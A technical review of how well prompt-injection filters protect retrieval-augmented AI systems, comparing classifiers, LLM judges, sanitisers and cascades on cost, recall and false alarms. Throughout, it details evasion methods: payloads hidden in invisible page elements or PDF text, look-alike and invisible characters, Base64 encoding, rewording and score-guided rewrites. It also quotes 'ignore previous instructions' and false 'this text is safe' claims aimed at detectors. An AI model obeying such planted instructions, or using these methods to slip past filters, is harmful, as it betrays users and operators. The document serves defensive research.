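|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block of override instructions | 59% | 44% | 15% | 92% |
| Model-written product review | 92% | 55% | 47% | 0% |
| Model-written buying advice | 95% | 50% | 54% | 0% |
| Instruction revised by a model | 88% | 57% | 40% | 0% |
| Optimised string of tokens | 71% | 1% | 1% | 68% |

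Prompt Guard 2 caught the attacks that mostly failed anyway and missed the ones that worked. Its recall averaged about 23% over the seven attacks. Weighting each attack by how often it succeeded in the whole system lowers this to about 9%, assuming the filter caught successful and failed attempts of the same type equally often. The reviews and buying advice fall outside Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack.

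The buying advice did better in the whole system than in the fixed set because it repeated the user's query, which helped the listing rank. The override instructions did worse in the whole system than in the fixed set. They took up much of a short product listing, which probably made it look less relevant. A payload would change the ranking less in a long article or on a page that already ranks near the top. When Yin and colleagues attacked products that ranked sixth, 88.5% remained in the top ten, compared with 79.9% of those that ranked tenth.

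Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on listings from 104 queries, with equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. On a balanced test, its average F1 was 96.9%, and about 3% of its alarms were false. On the listings the system actually retrieved, where roughly one in ten contained an attack, F1 fell to 81.2% and about 29% of alarms were false.

They attribute the increase to the smaller share of attacks, but that alone would raise the share of false alarms to only about 20%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps queries for which the attacked listing was no longer in the top ten. All seven attacks were in the training data, so the 96.9% is another result on familiar attacks.

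### What a fair comparison would need

All fifteen of Liu's detectors are supervised classifiers, and his two judges are the only systems he tested that weren't trained on labelled injections for this task. He didn't test MINE, perplexity filters, known-answer detection or decision models. Researchers who propose training-free filters mostly report attack success or answer accuracy on their own datasets, as Phan and colleagues do for MINE, so there is no common scale for ranking these filters against Liu's detectors.

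Using a public benchmark doesn't always solve this. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) tests its method on BIPIA, but reports two scores given by a language model instead of TPR and FPR. One counts an attack as successful if the reply shows any influence from the payload. The other rates how well the reply does the user's task, from 0 to 3, and gives 2 points for correctly recognising that the text lacks the necessary information. A filter that deleted every document could therefore get 2 of the 3 points.

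RAP-ID has a high detection rate on BIPIA, but its false-positive rate was measured on user prompts. Without knowing how often it flags clean BIPIA documents, we can't tell how much it was reacting to the injections and how much to the documents around them.

A fair test would run every filter on the same passages, including a clean copy of each attacked one. A RAG tester could adapt Liu's method by indexing a collection with and without payloads, but couldn't label the passages just by comparing the two versions. If the system cuts documents into passages of fixed length, inserting a payload shifts the boundaries of all later passages in that document, so they would differ from the clean versions even if they contained none of the payload. The tester therefore has to record where each payload begins and ends.

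For filters that give a score, the tester should set the threshold on separate benign passages and then report the FPR on the test passages. This takes more text than most benchmarks provide. Even with 1,000 independent benign passages, if 10 are false alarms, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

MINE has no false positive rate to match, so a tester could instead match the filters by how much they lower accuracy on clean questions. The tester could adjust each filter on one set of questions until accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, then compare attack success and accuracy on another set. A classifier that drops whole passages and a filter that keeps selected sentences would then face the same limit.

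The test should also include retrieval and ranking, so that attacks count only if they reach the model. It should use the same answering model and prompt for every filter.

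## Which filters still work when the injection is disguised?

An attacker can disguise a payload by changing its position in the document, its characters, its wording or its topic. The attack succeeds only if the answering model can still read the payload and follows it. Many disguises make that less likely, so a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't always mean that a filter detected the payload.

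### Hidden parts of a document

Web pages contain text that browsers don't display, such as invisible or off-screen elements, alt text for images and ARIA labels for screen readers. Putting a payload there hides it from people, but not from a filter that reads the same extracted text as the answering model. A phrase list or classifier should therefore do about as well on a hidden payload as on a visible one. A sanitiser deletes hidden elements whatever they contain, so it doesn't have to recognise the payload.

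The table gives Ghadamyari and Habibi's ASRs for each type of payload, with about 110 attacked pages per type. The answers come from the 8-billion-parameter model, again prompted to ignore retrieved instructions. The last column combines sanitising and normalising with Kev and the request for citations.

| Payload | No other defence | Sanitised and normalised | Kev alone | All mitigations and Kev |
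|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 43% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Invisible element | 26% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Off-screen text | 32% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Alt text | 38% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| ARIA label | 29% | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| SVG title | 36% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 1% | 32% | 0% | 7% |
| Look-alike letters | 20% | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Code block | 25% | 26% | 10% | 9% |

Sanitising stopped almost every attack in a hidden element. Kev did much worse than sanitising on some of these attacks, even though it read the page's HTML, and Kev had little or no effect on payloads in alt text and ARIA labels. The sanitiser had nothing to remove when payloads were in visible text, but Kev cut their attack success rate by about half.

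Sanitisers differ in what they delete. The sanitiser in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), whose benchmark design Ghadamyari and Habibi followed, cut the ASR from 34.0% to 12.3% for invisible elements and from 27.8% to 11.1% for alt text. It barely changed the ASR for ARIA labels (9.6% to 9.3%), presumably because it left the labels in place. An operator should check a sanitiser's output for each of these places before relying on it.

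In Guo and Wei's test, sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median query time of about one second, and normalising added 5. Using both lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about 2 percentage points. Some hidden text is useful, since a chart's alt text may be the only written version of its figures.

The two studies differ on whether asking for citations helps against visible instructions. Guo and Wei report that it cut these failures by 78%, but in Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests, attacks using visible text succeeded 40% of the time without the request and 42% with it. This may be because Guo and Wei's system rewrote any sentence that lacked a citation, while Ghadamyari and Habibi never checked the citations.

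### Text that only a PDF extractor reads

PDFs can hide text by making it white or tiny, using an invisible rendering mode, or placing it outside the page. After an extractor converts the file to plain text, the output no longer shows that the payload was invisible to human readers.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden payloads. Prompt Guard, given only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the payloads in the test set. Their own detector also used features of the file's structure, such as the amount of white or off-page text. It caught 971 of 973 payloads and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, a false positive rate of 4.0%.

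Structural features alone gave an F1 of at most 0.651, so the detector needed the text as well. A word-frequency classifier that used only the text got a perfect score, but it had learned to recognise markers that the generator placed around every payload. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed these markers from their combined detector's text input.

The detector did well on several methods of hiding text that were left out of its training data, but it failed on acrostics, in which certain letters of ordinary-looking text spell out the payload. It scored the attacked file above its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark measures only detection, so it is unclear whether an answering model would read an acrostic as an instruction.

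An operator could instead render each page as an image, run text recognition on it and discard any extracted text that doesn't appear in the image. This requires no examples of attacks. It should also work on searchable scans, which normally have an invisible text layer that matches the visible page, whereas a filter that treated all invisible text as suspicious would flag them.

### Altered characters

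An attacker can replace letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, insert invisible characters between them, or encode the whole payload. A phrase list should miss all three because the characters no longer match. A perplexity filter should flag them because broken words and encoded strings are improbable, but only if it runs before any step that restores the original text.

Filters that use an encoder are harder to predict. *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) tested prompts disguised with a combination of look-alike characters, invisible characters, and punctuation or emoji noise. Some of the disguised prompts were close to clean prompts in the encoder's vector space, even though classifiers still scored well at detecting them. A filter that uses vector similarity to compare prompts with a list of known attacks could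 miss such prompts.

Normalisation usually means converting text to a standard Unicode form called NFKC and deleting invisible characters. The rule library in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* does both before it looks for matches, and it has a separate rule for long strings that resemble encoded data. NFKC turns a full-width Latin "a" into an ordinary one, but it doesn't change the Cyrillic letter that looks like "a", because that is a different letter.

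This is why look-alike letters survive normalisation. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them against a detector of machine-written text, and 41% of attacks succeeded both before and after NFKC. The small drop that Ghadamyari and Habibi reported, from 20% to 17%, is consistent with this. A filter could use a table of look-alikes to map them to Latin letters, but this would also garble genuine Russian or Greek. An operator could keep the original text intact by changing only the copy that the filter reads.

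Code blocks are a related problem, because a system that answers programming questions can't delete or rewrite them freely. Altered characters in code made up 31% of the attacks that still succeeded against Guo and Wei's defences.

### When normalisation repairs the payload

The two studies got opposite results for invisible characters. In Guo and Wei's test, normalisation cut the ASR from 23.2% to 7.8%. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's, the attack succeeded on 1 of 109 pages with no defence and on 35 after sanitising and normalising. The invisible characters had garbled the instruction for the answering model too, and deleting them made it readable again.

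The answering models may have differed in how well they read disguised text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that many models still did well on reasoning problems that contained several times more invisible characters than visible ones. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested instructions written entirely in invisible characters, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to read different encodings. However, both RAG studies included Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so this difference probably isn't the whole explanation.

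It also wouldn't explain why so few attacks succeeded after Guo and Wei normalised the text. Deleting invisible characters from between the letters leaves a plain instruction, which should work about as well as any other visible one. Some of their payloads may have consisted entirely of invisible characters, as in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, and normalisation would have deleted those completely. This is only a guess, because Guo and Wei don't describe how they inserted the characters. Ghadamyari and Habibi had to build their own pages because the originals weren't released.

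Normalisation is safer when combined with a detector. With all the mitigations in place, adding the detector Kev cut the attack success rate for invisible characters from 39% to 7%. Leaving the text unnormalised would have worked better in that test, but a model that can read the text despite the invisible characters would then follow the payload.

### Classifiers on disguised text

Trained models also make more mistakes when characters change. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested fifteen safety models on Russian requests, both plain and disguised by methods such as transliteration, inserted symbols and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. Twelve missed more harmful requests when the text was disguised. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, for example, missed 8% of the plain ones and 15% of the disguised ones. The other three, all versions of Llama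 Guard, missed fewer but flagged more harmless requests. Llama Guard 4's FPR rose from 7% to 24%.

Oblakov and colleagues trained their own model on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless texts, so that it wouldn't treat a disguise alone as evidence of harm. Its false positive rate still rose from 2% to 13%, and it flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Few documents contain text like that, but badly scanned ones might cause similar errors.

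These tests measure how well models detect harmful requests, not injections, and each model used its default threshold, so the results don't show how many encoded injections a classifier would catch at a 1% FPR. The direction of the errors is still informative, because if a disguise raises both misses and false alarms, moving the threshold can't reduce both.

### Changed wording

Paraphrasing the injection should defeat phrase lists and leave perplexity low. An LLM judge should still detect the injection because its meaning is the same, and MINE should be unaffected as long as the payload stays off topic.

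Ghadamyari and Habibi had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite every payload in three ways: as a paraphrase, with a false claim of authority, and in a form designed to satisfy the answering model's own prompt. Without a filter, 3.3% to 7.2% of the rewrites succeeded, compared with 27.9% of the originals. The mitigations lowered this to between 0.6% and 2.1%, and adding Kev made no clear difference. Kev did help with a fourth version, which altered the characters, reducing the attack success rate from 8.0% to 2.5%.

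Rewriting doesn't always weaken a payload. In Phan and colleagues' tests on short documents, a conversational lead-in raised the attack success rate (ASR) against an undefended 70-billion-parameter model from 37.2% to 97.8%. Guo and Wei's adaptive payloads, tested on 2,350 real web pages, raised the ASR from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences on. Ghadamyari and Habibi's rewriting model may have written poor attacks.

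They also tested an attacker who could see Kev's scores. On 200 attacked pages, Llama 3.3 rewrote the payload up to eight times, receiving the score and the answering model's reply after each attempt. Every page ended up scoring below 0.35, under the threshold of 0.5. The ASR for the rewritten payloads was 3.5% with Kev and the other mitigations, and 6.5% with the other mitigations alone. For the original payloads, the figures were 6.5% and 14.5%.

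The attacker therefore lost more by weakening the instruction than it gained by getting past the filter. Ghadamyari and Habibi point out that the AI also stops obeying rewrites that no longer address it. But 3.5% and 6.5% of 200 are only 7 and 13 successes, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also come from Kev's separate check for misleading pages, since the instruction check can't have removed any pages if Kev scored them all below its threshold. An attacker with more attempts or a better rewriting model might find wording that passes the filter and still works.

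Several kinds of filter do poorly on instructions written like ordinary documentation. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested malicious steps in installation files and found that rule-based scanners raised too many false alarms, while judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, given only a minimal prompt, missed most of the attacks. Fomin found that changing only a judge's prompt can raise its recall on indirect injections from 11% to 93%, while its FPR rises from 1.4% to 18.9%. A better prompt might therefore catch more malicious documentation, but it would probably also flag more real installation guides.

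An attacker can also aim false authority at the filter, though a disguise that works against one kind of filter can make the attack easier for another to catch. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, added a sentence to about 210 attacks telling the detector that the text was safe. A judge based on Qwen2.5 7B then missed 80.9% of the attacks, up from 70.8%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 4.3%, down from 55.7%, because the added sentence resembles the explicit attacks the classifier was trained on.

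Translating a payload should defeat a phrase list that doesn't cover the language. The rules in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* include English and German forms of "ignore previous instructions", but a Russian version would pass. Multilingual models do better. Oblakov and colleagues compared English and Russian versions of the same 4,417 injections, and ten of the fifteen models caught more of the Russian ones. But recall for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 71% in English to 60% in Russian. The test included no harmless Russian prompts, so some of the higher recall could come from models flagging more Russian text in general.

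### Payloads that blend into their surroundings

MINE is the filter most vulnerable to payloads on the user's topic, as shown by its ASR of 23% against them in long documents. A classifier that reads only the passage shouldn't be affected by whether the payload matches the question, but harmless text around the payload may still lower its score.

To test this, Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then used the same threshold on emails and tables from BIPIA. One group of payloads contained scams or misinformation. The other told the model to change its output, for example by translating or encoding it, but the payloads themselves were in plain text.

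| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Scams and misinformation caught | Output changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 14.5% | 78.3% | 30.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 53.3% | 19.5% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged a larger share of harmless documents than of attacked ones. The judge had a less serious problem, a threshold set too high for this kind of text. Its AUROC on the output changes was 0.909, so it mostly ranked attacks above harmless documents, and an operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks before false alarms became a problem.

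Biswas also placed the same harmlessly worded instructions in 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. ProtectAI v2 gave them an average score of 0.600 in the padding but only 0.007 in the document, so the coherent text was hiding the instructions. Prompt Guard 2 scored them near zero in both. Scoring each sentence separately should therefore help ProtectAI v2 but wouldn't help Prompt Guard 2, and it would create more chances for false alarms.

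Biswas emphasises that the attacks these classifiers missed scored very close to zero. This is partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and any missed attack had to score below them. The low scores still matter in practice, because an operator who sends only middling scores for a further check would miss these attacks.

### Does it help never to have seen an attack?

Phan and colleagues argue that MINE works regardless of the style of attack, while supervised detectors need retraining for each new style. This is true of some classifiers. Prompt Guard 2, for example, had almost no effect on InjecAgent payloads without an override phrase.

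Their own results don't fully support the argument, however. INDIRECT-PIA was trained only on bare instructions, yet it stopped every other style of attack on the SQuAD documents. It often lost the answer too.

Fomin's more direct comparison used collections left out of the training of his linear probe. The probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections at an FPR of 3.5%, while a judge with no task-specific training caught 46.0%. Training on labelled attacks helped even with attacks from unfamiliar sources, at least compared with that judge and prompt.

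Training-free filters rely on assumptions about attacks instead of labels. Perplexity filters rely on attacks being oddly worded, and MINE relies on the payload being off-topic. An attacker can break these assumptions without knowing a classifier's training data. Phan and colleagues also didn't test MINE on look-alike letters, invisible characters or encoded text, so its results cover only some of the disguises described here.

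When a filter's assumption is stated, an operator can work out in advance which payloads will break it. It is much harder to tell what a trained classifier has learned, as ProtectAI v2's sensitivity to the surrounding text shows. But when a classifier misses a new kind of attack, its developers can retrain it on examples of that attack. More examples won't help MINE catch an on-topic payload, so the operator would need a second filter that doesn't rely on relevance.

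## How should a cheap filter be placed ahead of an expensive check?

In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute runs first, and its result decides whether a more compute-intensive check, such as an LLM judge, also runs. Sending fewer passages to the judge reduces compute, but protection depends on how the first filter handles the rest.

### Three ways to connect two filters

In a clearing cascade, the first filter sends suspicious passages to the judge and lets everything else into the prompt. The judge never checks a payload that the filter clears, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the filter's. False alarms become rarer because the system discards a benign passage only if both the filter and the judge flag it.

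In a blocking cascade, the first filter removes the passages it scores highest and sends the rest to the judge. An injection gets through only if both the filter and the judge miss it, but the judge can't restore a benign passage that the filter removed.

A two-threshold cascade blocks passages that the filter scores above an upper threshold, clears those below a lower one, and sends only the rest to the LLM judge.

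Suppose 40% of injections score above the upper threshold, 45% score in the middle and 15% score below the lower threshold. For benign passages, the corresponding shares are 0.5%, 9.5% and 90%. Suppose also that the judge catches 99% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the benign passages it reads, and that injections are too rare to affect the number of judge calls. The table uses the prices given earlier for Kev and the 70-billion-parameter judge.

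| Arrangement | Recall | FPR | Passages judged | Cost per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 99.0% | 1.0% | 100% | $0.148 |
| Clearing cascade | 84.2% | 0.1% | 10% | $0.030 |
| Blocking cascade | 99.4% | 1.5% | 99.5% | $0.162 |
| Two thresholds | 84.6% | 0.6% | 9.5% | $0.029 |

The blocking cascade costs more than the judge alone, because almost every passage is benign and still needs judging. For the same reason, adding an upper threshold to the clearing cascade saves less than a tenth of a cent per 1,000 passages, and it raises the FPR about sixfold. Blocking makes more sense when hostile pages are common, or when the cheap filter catches attacks that the judge tends to miss.

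### Cost and delay

The average cost per passage is:

cost = c1 + e × c2

Here c1 is the cost of the cheap filter, c2 the cost of the judge, and e the share of passages escalated to the judge. With the prices above, escalating 10% of passages costs 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.148, or about $0.03 per 1,000 passages. The cascade is cheaper than sending every passage to the judge as long as e is below 1 − c1/c2, or about 90%.

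Escalating 10% of passages is plausible for these two models. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests, Kev at a threshold of 0.5 dropped 11% of the passages retrieved for clean questions, though many of those were probably written to mislead.

The cascade may still be slower than the judge. If each passage has an independent 10% chance of escalation, 65% of queries that retrieve ten passages will have at least one escalated. If Kev checks the ten passages one at a time and a hosted judge checks passages all at once, then at the speeds given earlier the cascade would take an average of 0.76 + 0.65 × 1.15, or about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for the judge alone. To be faster, the cascade would have to escalate fewer than about 4% of passages or run Kev on several passages at once.

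### Recall when the filters make similar mistakes

If the first pass escalates 85% of injections and the judge catches 99% of those, the cascade catches 0.85 × 0.99, or about 84%. A perfect judge would raise this only to 85%, so lowering the first pass's threshold would help more than improving the judge.

This calculation needs the judge's recall on the escalated injections, which may differ from its recall on all injections. Suppose the filter and the judge each catch 80% of injections. If their errors are independent, a clearing cascade catches 64%. If they miss the same attacks, it catches 80%, because the judge catches every injection the filter escalates. If they have no misses in common, it catches 60%.

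Shared mistakes weaken a blocking cascade. The same two filters would catch 96% of injections if their errors were independent, but 80% if they missed the same attacks. An operator should therefore test the whole cascade instead of multiplying figures from separate tests.

Overlap between the two detectors' errors also affects the false alarm rate. Kev wrongly flagged 2.2% of the hard negatives and the 70-billion-parameter judge flagged 18.3%. A clearing cascade of the two would flag far fewer than the judge alone: 0.4% if their errors were independent, and 2.2% if the judge also flagged every one that Kev did.

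The cascade would give up some protection in return. With the other mitigations in place, the judge cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, but a clearing cascade could hardly do better than Kev's 5.7%. Lowering Kev's threshold to 0.35 would reduce that limit to 2.9% but escalate 27.4% of hard negatives to the judge. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested the two filters only separately, so the cascade's 5.7% and 2.9% are limits rather than measured results.

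### First screens that only clear

A clearing cascade can save a great deal when the cheap filter has high recall on the operator's own documents. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe one they built at the hiring company Indeed to find instructions hidden in CVs, such as an order to rate the candidate highly. They fine-tuned a released injection classifier with about 600 million parameters and set its threshold to catch 99% of injections in a synthetic test set. GPT-5-mini then reads only the CVs the classifier flags.

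The table shows their results with GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting. The recall and FPR come from 168 injected and 1,777 benign CVs submitted by real applicants. The FPRs are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| | GPT-5-mini alone | RAPIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Implied FPR | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mean time | 2,441 ms | 115 ms |
| 95th percentile of time | 4,763 ms | 30 ms |
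| 99th percentile of time | 5,533 ms | 3,385 ms |
| API cost per million CVs | $389 | $13.70 |

The classifier takes 29 milliseconds on average and forwards 3.52% of benign CVs, so the mean time for a benign CV is 29 + 0.0352 × 2,441, or about 115 milliseconds. Forwarded CVs still take seconds, because each needs a full call to GPT-5-mini. This delay would be more common in a RAG system, where about 30% of queries with ten passages would have to wait for the judge at the same forwarding rate.

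The $13.70 leaves out the cost of running the classifier. Running it for 29 milliseconds per CV would add about $18 per million CVs on the type of GPU that Augey and colleagues rented for training at $2.24 an hour. The cascade would still cost about a twelfth as much as GPT-5-mini alone.

The recall figures may be too high. Augey and colleagues found the real injections with the help of a monitoring system that uses a language model to flag suspicious CVs, so the test set probably leaves out attacks that such a model misses.

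Encoded payloads show the limit on recall. Augey and colleagues encoded simple override instructions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Four verifiers (two GPT-5-mini settings and two Qwen models) caught 98% to 100% of these attacks when they read every CV, but each caught 83% when placed behind the classifier.

Augey and colleagues recommend having the language model also check a random sample of the CVs that the classifier clears, to find such misses. They estimate that at least 0.01% of CVs contain injections, or 100 per million. If the cascade misses two of those 100, checking 1% of the cleared CVs would find about one miss in every 50 million CVs, at a cost of roughly $190. That is practical for a company that processes millions of CVs a day, but most RAG operators would wait years for a single example. They would learn more by testing the first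 pass on payloads they plant themselves.

The first screen can also be much simpler. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) trained a linear classifier on 5,000 public texts, with strings of three to five characters as features. Corll matched attacks with benign texts of similar language, format, topic and length, for much the same reason that Kale and Vishwanath added matched negatives. The classifier checks a text in a median of 0.13 milliseconds, without a GPU or a language model.

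On 524 test texts, Corll's classifier caught 96.0% of attacks and flagged 11.2% of benign texts. The 22-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 44.4% and flagged 5.1%, with a median time of 49 milliseconds. A set of 75 regular expressions caught 14.1%. The comparison favours Corll's classifier because its training texts covered the same attack types and languages as the test, while Prompt Guard 2 uses a narrower definition of an attack. Both models used their default thresholds, so the comparison isn't at equal false positive rates.

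Corll also tested 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks. The linear classifier flagged 51.9% of them at the default threshold and 12.3% at a higher one. Used as a blocker at the default threshold, it would remove about half of such documents from a security team's library. In a clearing cascade, each false alarm would instead trigger one judge call. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, checking 1,000 of these documents would cost about 8 cents, roughly half the price of judging them all. Checking 1,000 texts like the benign ones in the main test would cost about 2 cents.

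The classifier is part of a system called Parapet, which can pass texts on to Prompt Guard 2 for further checking. Corll reports results for each layer separately. If Prompt Guard 2 made the final decision on everything the linear classifier flagged, the cascade couldn't catch more than 44.4% of the attacks in Corll's test. A clearing cascade can't have higher recall than the weaker of its two filters, so a small classifier with a narrow definition makes a poor final check.

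### Letting cheap detectors block

SCOUT chooses among lightweight detectors for each text to make better use of them. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it seven, including pattern rules, several small classifiers and Attention Tracker, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

For each new text, SCOUT finds the ten most similar of 400 stored examples and looks up how each detector handled them. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model uses this record to predict which detectors will be right. SCOUT runs those detectors in parallel and takes a weighted vote. If the vote is decisive enough, SCOUT blocks or clears the text. Otherwise, it calls the judge, unless the model predicts that the judge will be wrong.

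Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT, which sends only some texts to an LLM judge, on 255 attacks and 195 benign texts. SCOUT caught 93.7% of the attacks, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o alone, and took 395 seconds for the whole set instead of 656. However, it wrongly flagged 7.2% of the benign texts, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. It called the judge for 256 of the 450 texts, or 57%, so it would save at most 43% of the judge's fees.

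SCOUT can catch more attacks than its judge alone because the light detectors block some that GPT-4o would miss. The table counts errors by the part of the system that made the final decision.

| Final decision | Texts | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of light detectors | 194 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 256 | 14 | 1 |

Nearly all the false alarms came from texts that the lightweight detectors blocked on their own. Having GPT-4o confirm every block would probably have prevented most of these, but it would also have let through any attacks that only the lightweight detectors detected.

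A simpler cascade with the same detectors but no predictions caught 91.0% of attacks in 463 seconds. By choosing which detectors to use, SCOUT caught seven more attacks and saved about a minute. This small gain is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues chose some of SCOUT's settings using results on these same 450 texts.

SCOUT used the same settings on three other benchmarks. On 1,000 BIPIA texts, it missed 2.6% of attacks and flagged 3.2% of benign texts, compared with 4.4% and 16.8% for GPT-4o. It also took less than a fifth of the time GPT-4o did. Several of the light detectors had been trained on other BIPIA examples, which probably helped. On IHEval, which tests conflicts between instructions of different authority, most of the light detectors did little better than guessing. SCOUT missed 13.8% of those attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o. None of the tests included an attacker who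 tried to fool the selection of detectors.

### Why projected savings may not appear

The cost formula assumes the escalated share is known, but an operator learns it only after setting thresholds that are safe enough. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in systems that search documents by meaning, for example to find every court opinion that reverses a lower court's ruling. A cheap model classifies the clear cases and a large language model classifies the rest. Hou and colleagues ran four such systems on ten tasks, aiming to match the large model's decisions on 95% of documents.

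Two of the systems, LOTUS and BARGAIN, used the same small language model. With the best possible thresholds, they could have skipped almost the same share of large-model calls on every task. In practice, LOTUS skipped 83% on average and BARGAIN 49%, because they set their thresholds differently. On a set of legal contracts, LOTUS skipped 82% and BARGAIN only 11%, but LOTUS fell short of the accuracy target in 13 of 100 runs. An operator who expects to skip as many calls as LOTUS but sets thresholds cautiously could easily skip only as many as BARGAIN.

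The cheap model's price also matters more when it is close to the judge's. Hou and colleagues' small Qwen model cost $0.08 per million input tokens, and the large one cost $0.29. At those prices, a cascade saves money only if it escalates fewer than 72% of documents, ignoring other costs.

Setting up the cascade can cost more than running it. Each system had the large model label 10% of the documents to set thresholds, and one system, ScaleDoc, had it label another 10% to train its cheap model. ScaleDoc used fewer paid tokens than the large model alone on all ten tasks, but it was faster on only three because preparing the documents took so long. Task Cascade, which has a language model design a sequence of simpler questions, cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as asking the large model about every document.

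Set-up costs should matter less for an injection filter, because it applies the same test to every passage for as long as it runs. Labeling 2,000 passages with the 70-billion-parameter judge costs about 30 cents. But if one passage in a thousand contains an injection, those 2,000 will include only about two, far too few to measure recall, so the operator has to plant attacks.

Accuracy is also the wrong target because injections are so rare. At one injection per thousand passages, a filter that clears everything is 99.9% accurate. Even in Hou and colleagues' tests, where the classes were much closer in size, the systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points when 10% of documents matched the question, and by less than 3 points when 90% did. An operator should set the lower threshold by recall on injections, then measure how many benign passages the filter escalates.

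That share depends on the documents. Hou and colleagues found that all four systems could skip more than 95% of calls on the documents where the large model was most confident, but less than 35% where it was least confident. Manuals and security bulletins are likely to be difficult documents for an injection filter. The share can also change as the documents change. The filter scores every passage anyway, so the operator can monitor its scores without calling the judge, and recalibrate when they shift.

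### At indexing, before ranking or after retrieval

The same cascade costs very different amounts at different points in the pipeline. The table uses the same unit costs as before.

| Where the check runs | Passages checked | Kev | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| At indexing | 1 million, once | $15 | $148 |
| Before the final ranking | 30 per query | $0.45 per 1,000 queries | $4.44 per 1,000 queries |
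| After retrieval | 10 per query | $0.15 per 1,000 queries | $1.48 per 1,000 queries |

For a stable collection of a million passages, judging every passage at indexing costs as much as judging ten passages for each of 100,000 queries. No user is waiting, so the judge's speed hardly matters. With 100 calls running at once, the job would take a little over three hours. A cascade that sent only 10% of the passages to the judge would save about $118, which may not be worth the injections it would miss. Cascades are more useful for collections that change constantly and for live web pages, which the operator can't check in advance.

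In Ghadamyari and Habibi's clickbait experiment, checking pages before the final ranking was worth the extra work when most of the pages were fake. The experiment used 200 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions and passages, and added up to 20 fake pages to the ten original passages for each question. Kev judged whether each page was filler or meant to mislead. The table also includes results for a pool with a smaller share of fake pages.

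| Filter position | Accuracy, one third fake | Accuracy, two thirds fake |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 28% |
| Final ten only | 78% | 23% |
| Whole pool, before ranking | 84% | 83% |

With no fake pages, accuracy was 84%. The clickbait ranked high enough to make up 92% of the top ten when two thirds of the pool was fake. When a third of the pool was fake, about half of the top ten were real, and filtering only those ten lowered accuracy by just six percentage points. For an operator who checks 30 candidates per query, a cascade that escalates 10% of passages would lower the bill from $4.44 to about $0.89 per 1,000 queries.

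A filter on the user's message can't replace any of these checks. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* combines such a filter with two other defences. One marks retrieved text as less authoritative than the operator's instructions when the system builds the prompt, and the other checks the model's answer. The combination cut the average attack success rate across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8% and a median delay of 61 milliseconds.

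These figures cover attacks in user messages as well as in documents. The message filter never reads retrieved documents, so only the other two defences can stop a payload planted in one. They have to stop it each time a user's question retrieves the document, whereas a filter at indexing can remove it once.

### Reusing a result

An operator can avoid repeated checks by caching each passage's score the first time a filter processes it. The cache should identify a passage by its exact text, since a web page can change while its address stays the same. It should also record the filter's version and the wording of any prompt, because changing either makes old scores unreliable. Storing the score instead of only the decision lets the operator move the threshold later without rechecking every passage.

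This works only if the score depends on the passage alone. MINE's selection also depends on the question and the other retrieved passages, so it has to run again for each query. The operator could still store the span vectors, leaving only the question to encode and a short calculation to do. A judge that reads the user's question also has to run again for each query, because its verdict for one question may be wrong for another.

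In a cascade, the filter can score every passage at indexing, and the judge can read a flagged passage together with the question only when the retriever returns it. The judge then never runs on flagged passages that nobody retrieves, and users wait for it only when their question retrieves a flagged passage.

### Dropping or quarantining

Dropping flagged passages is simple, but the operator may never learn about a false alarm or an attack. Quarantining keeps a flagged passage out of the prompt but stores it with its score, so an LLM judge or a person can restore it.

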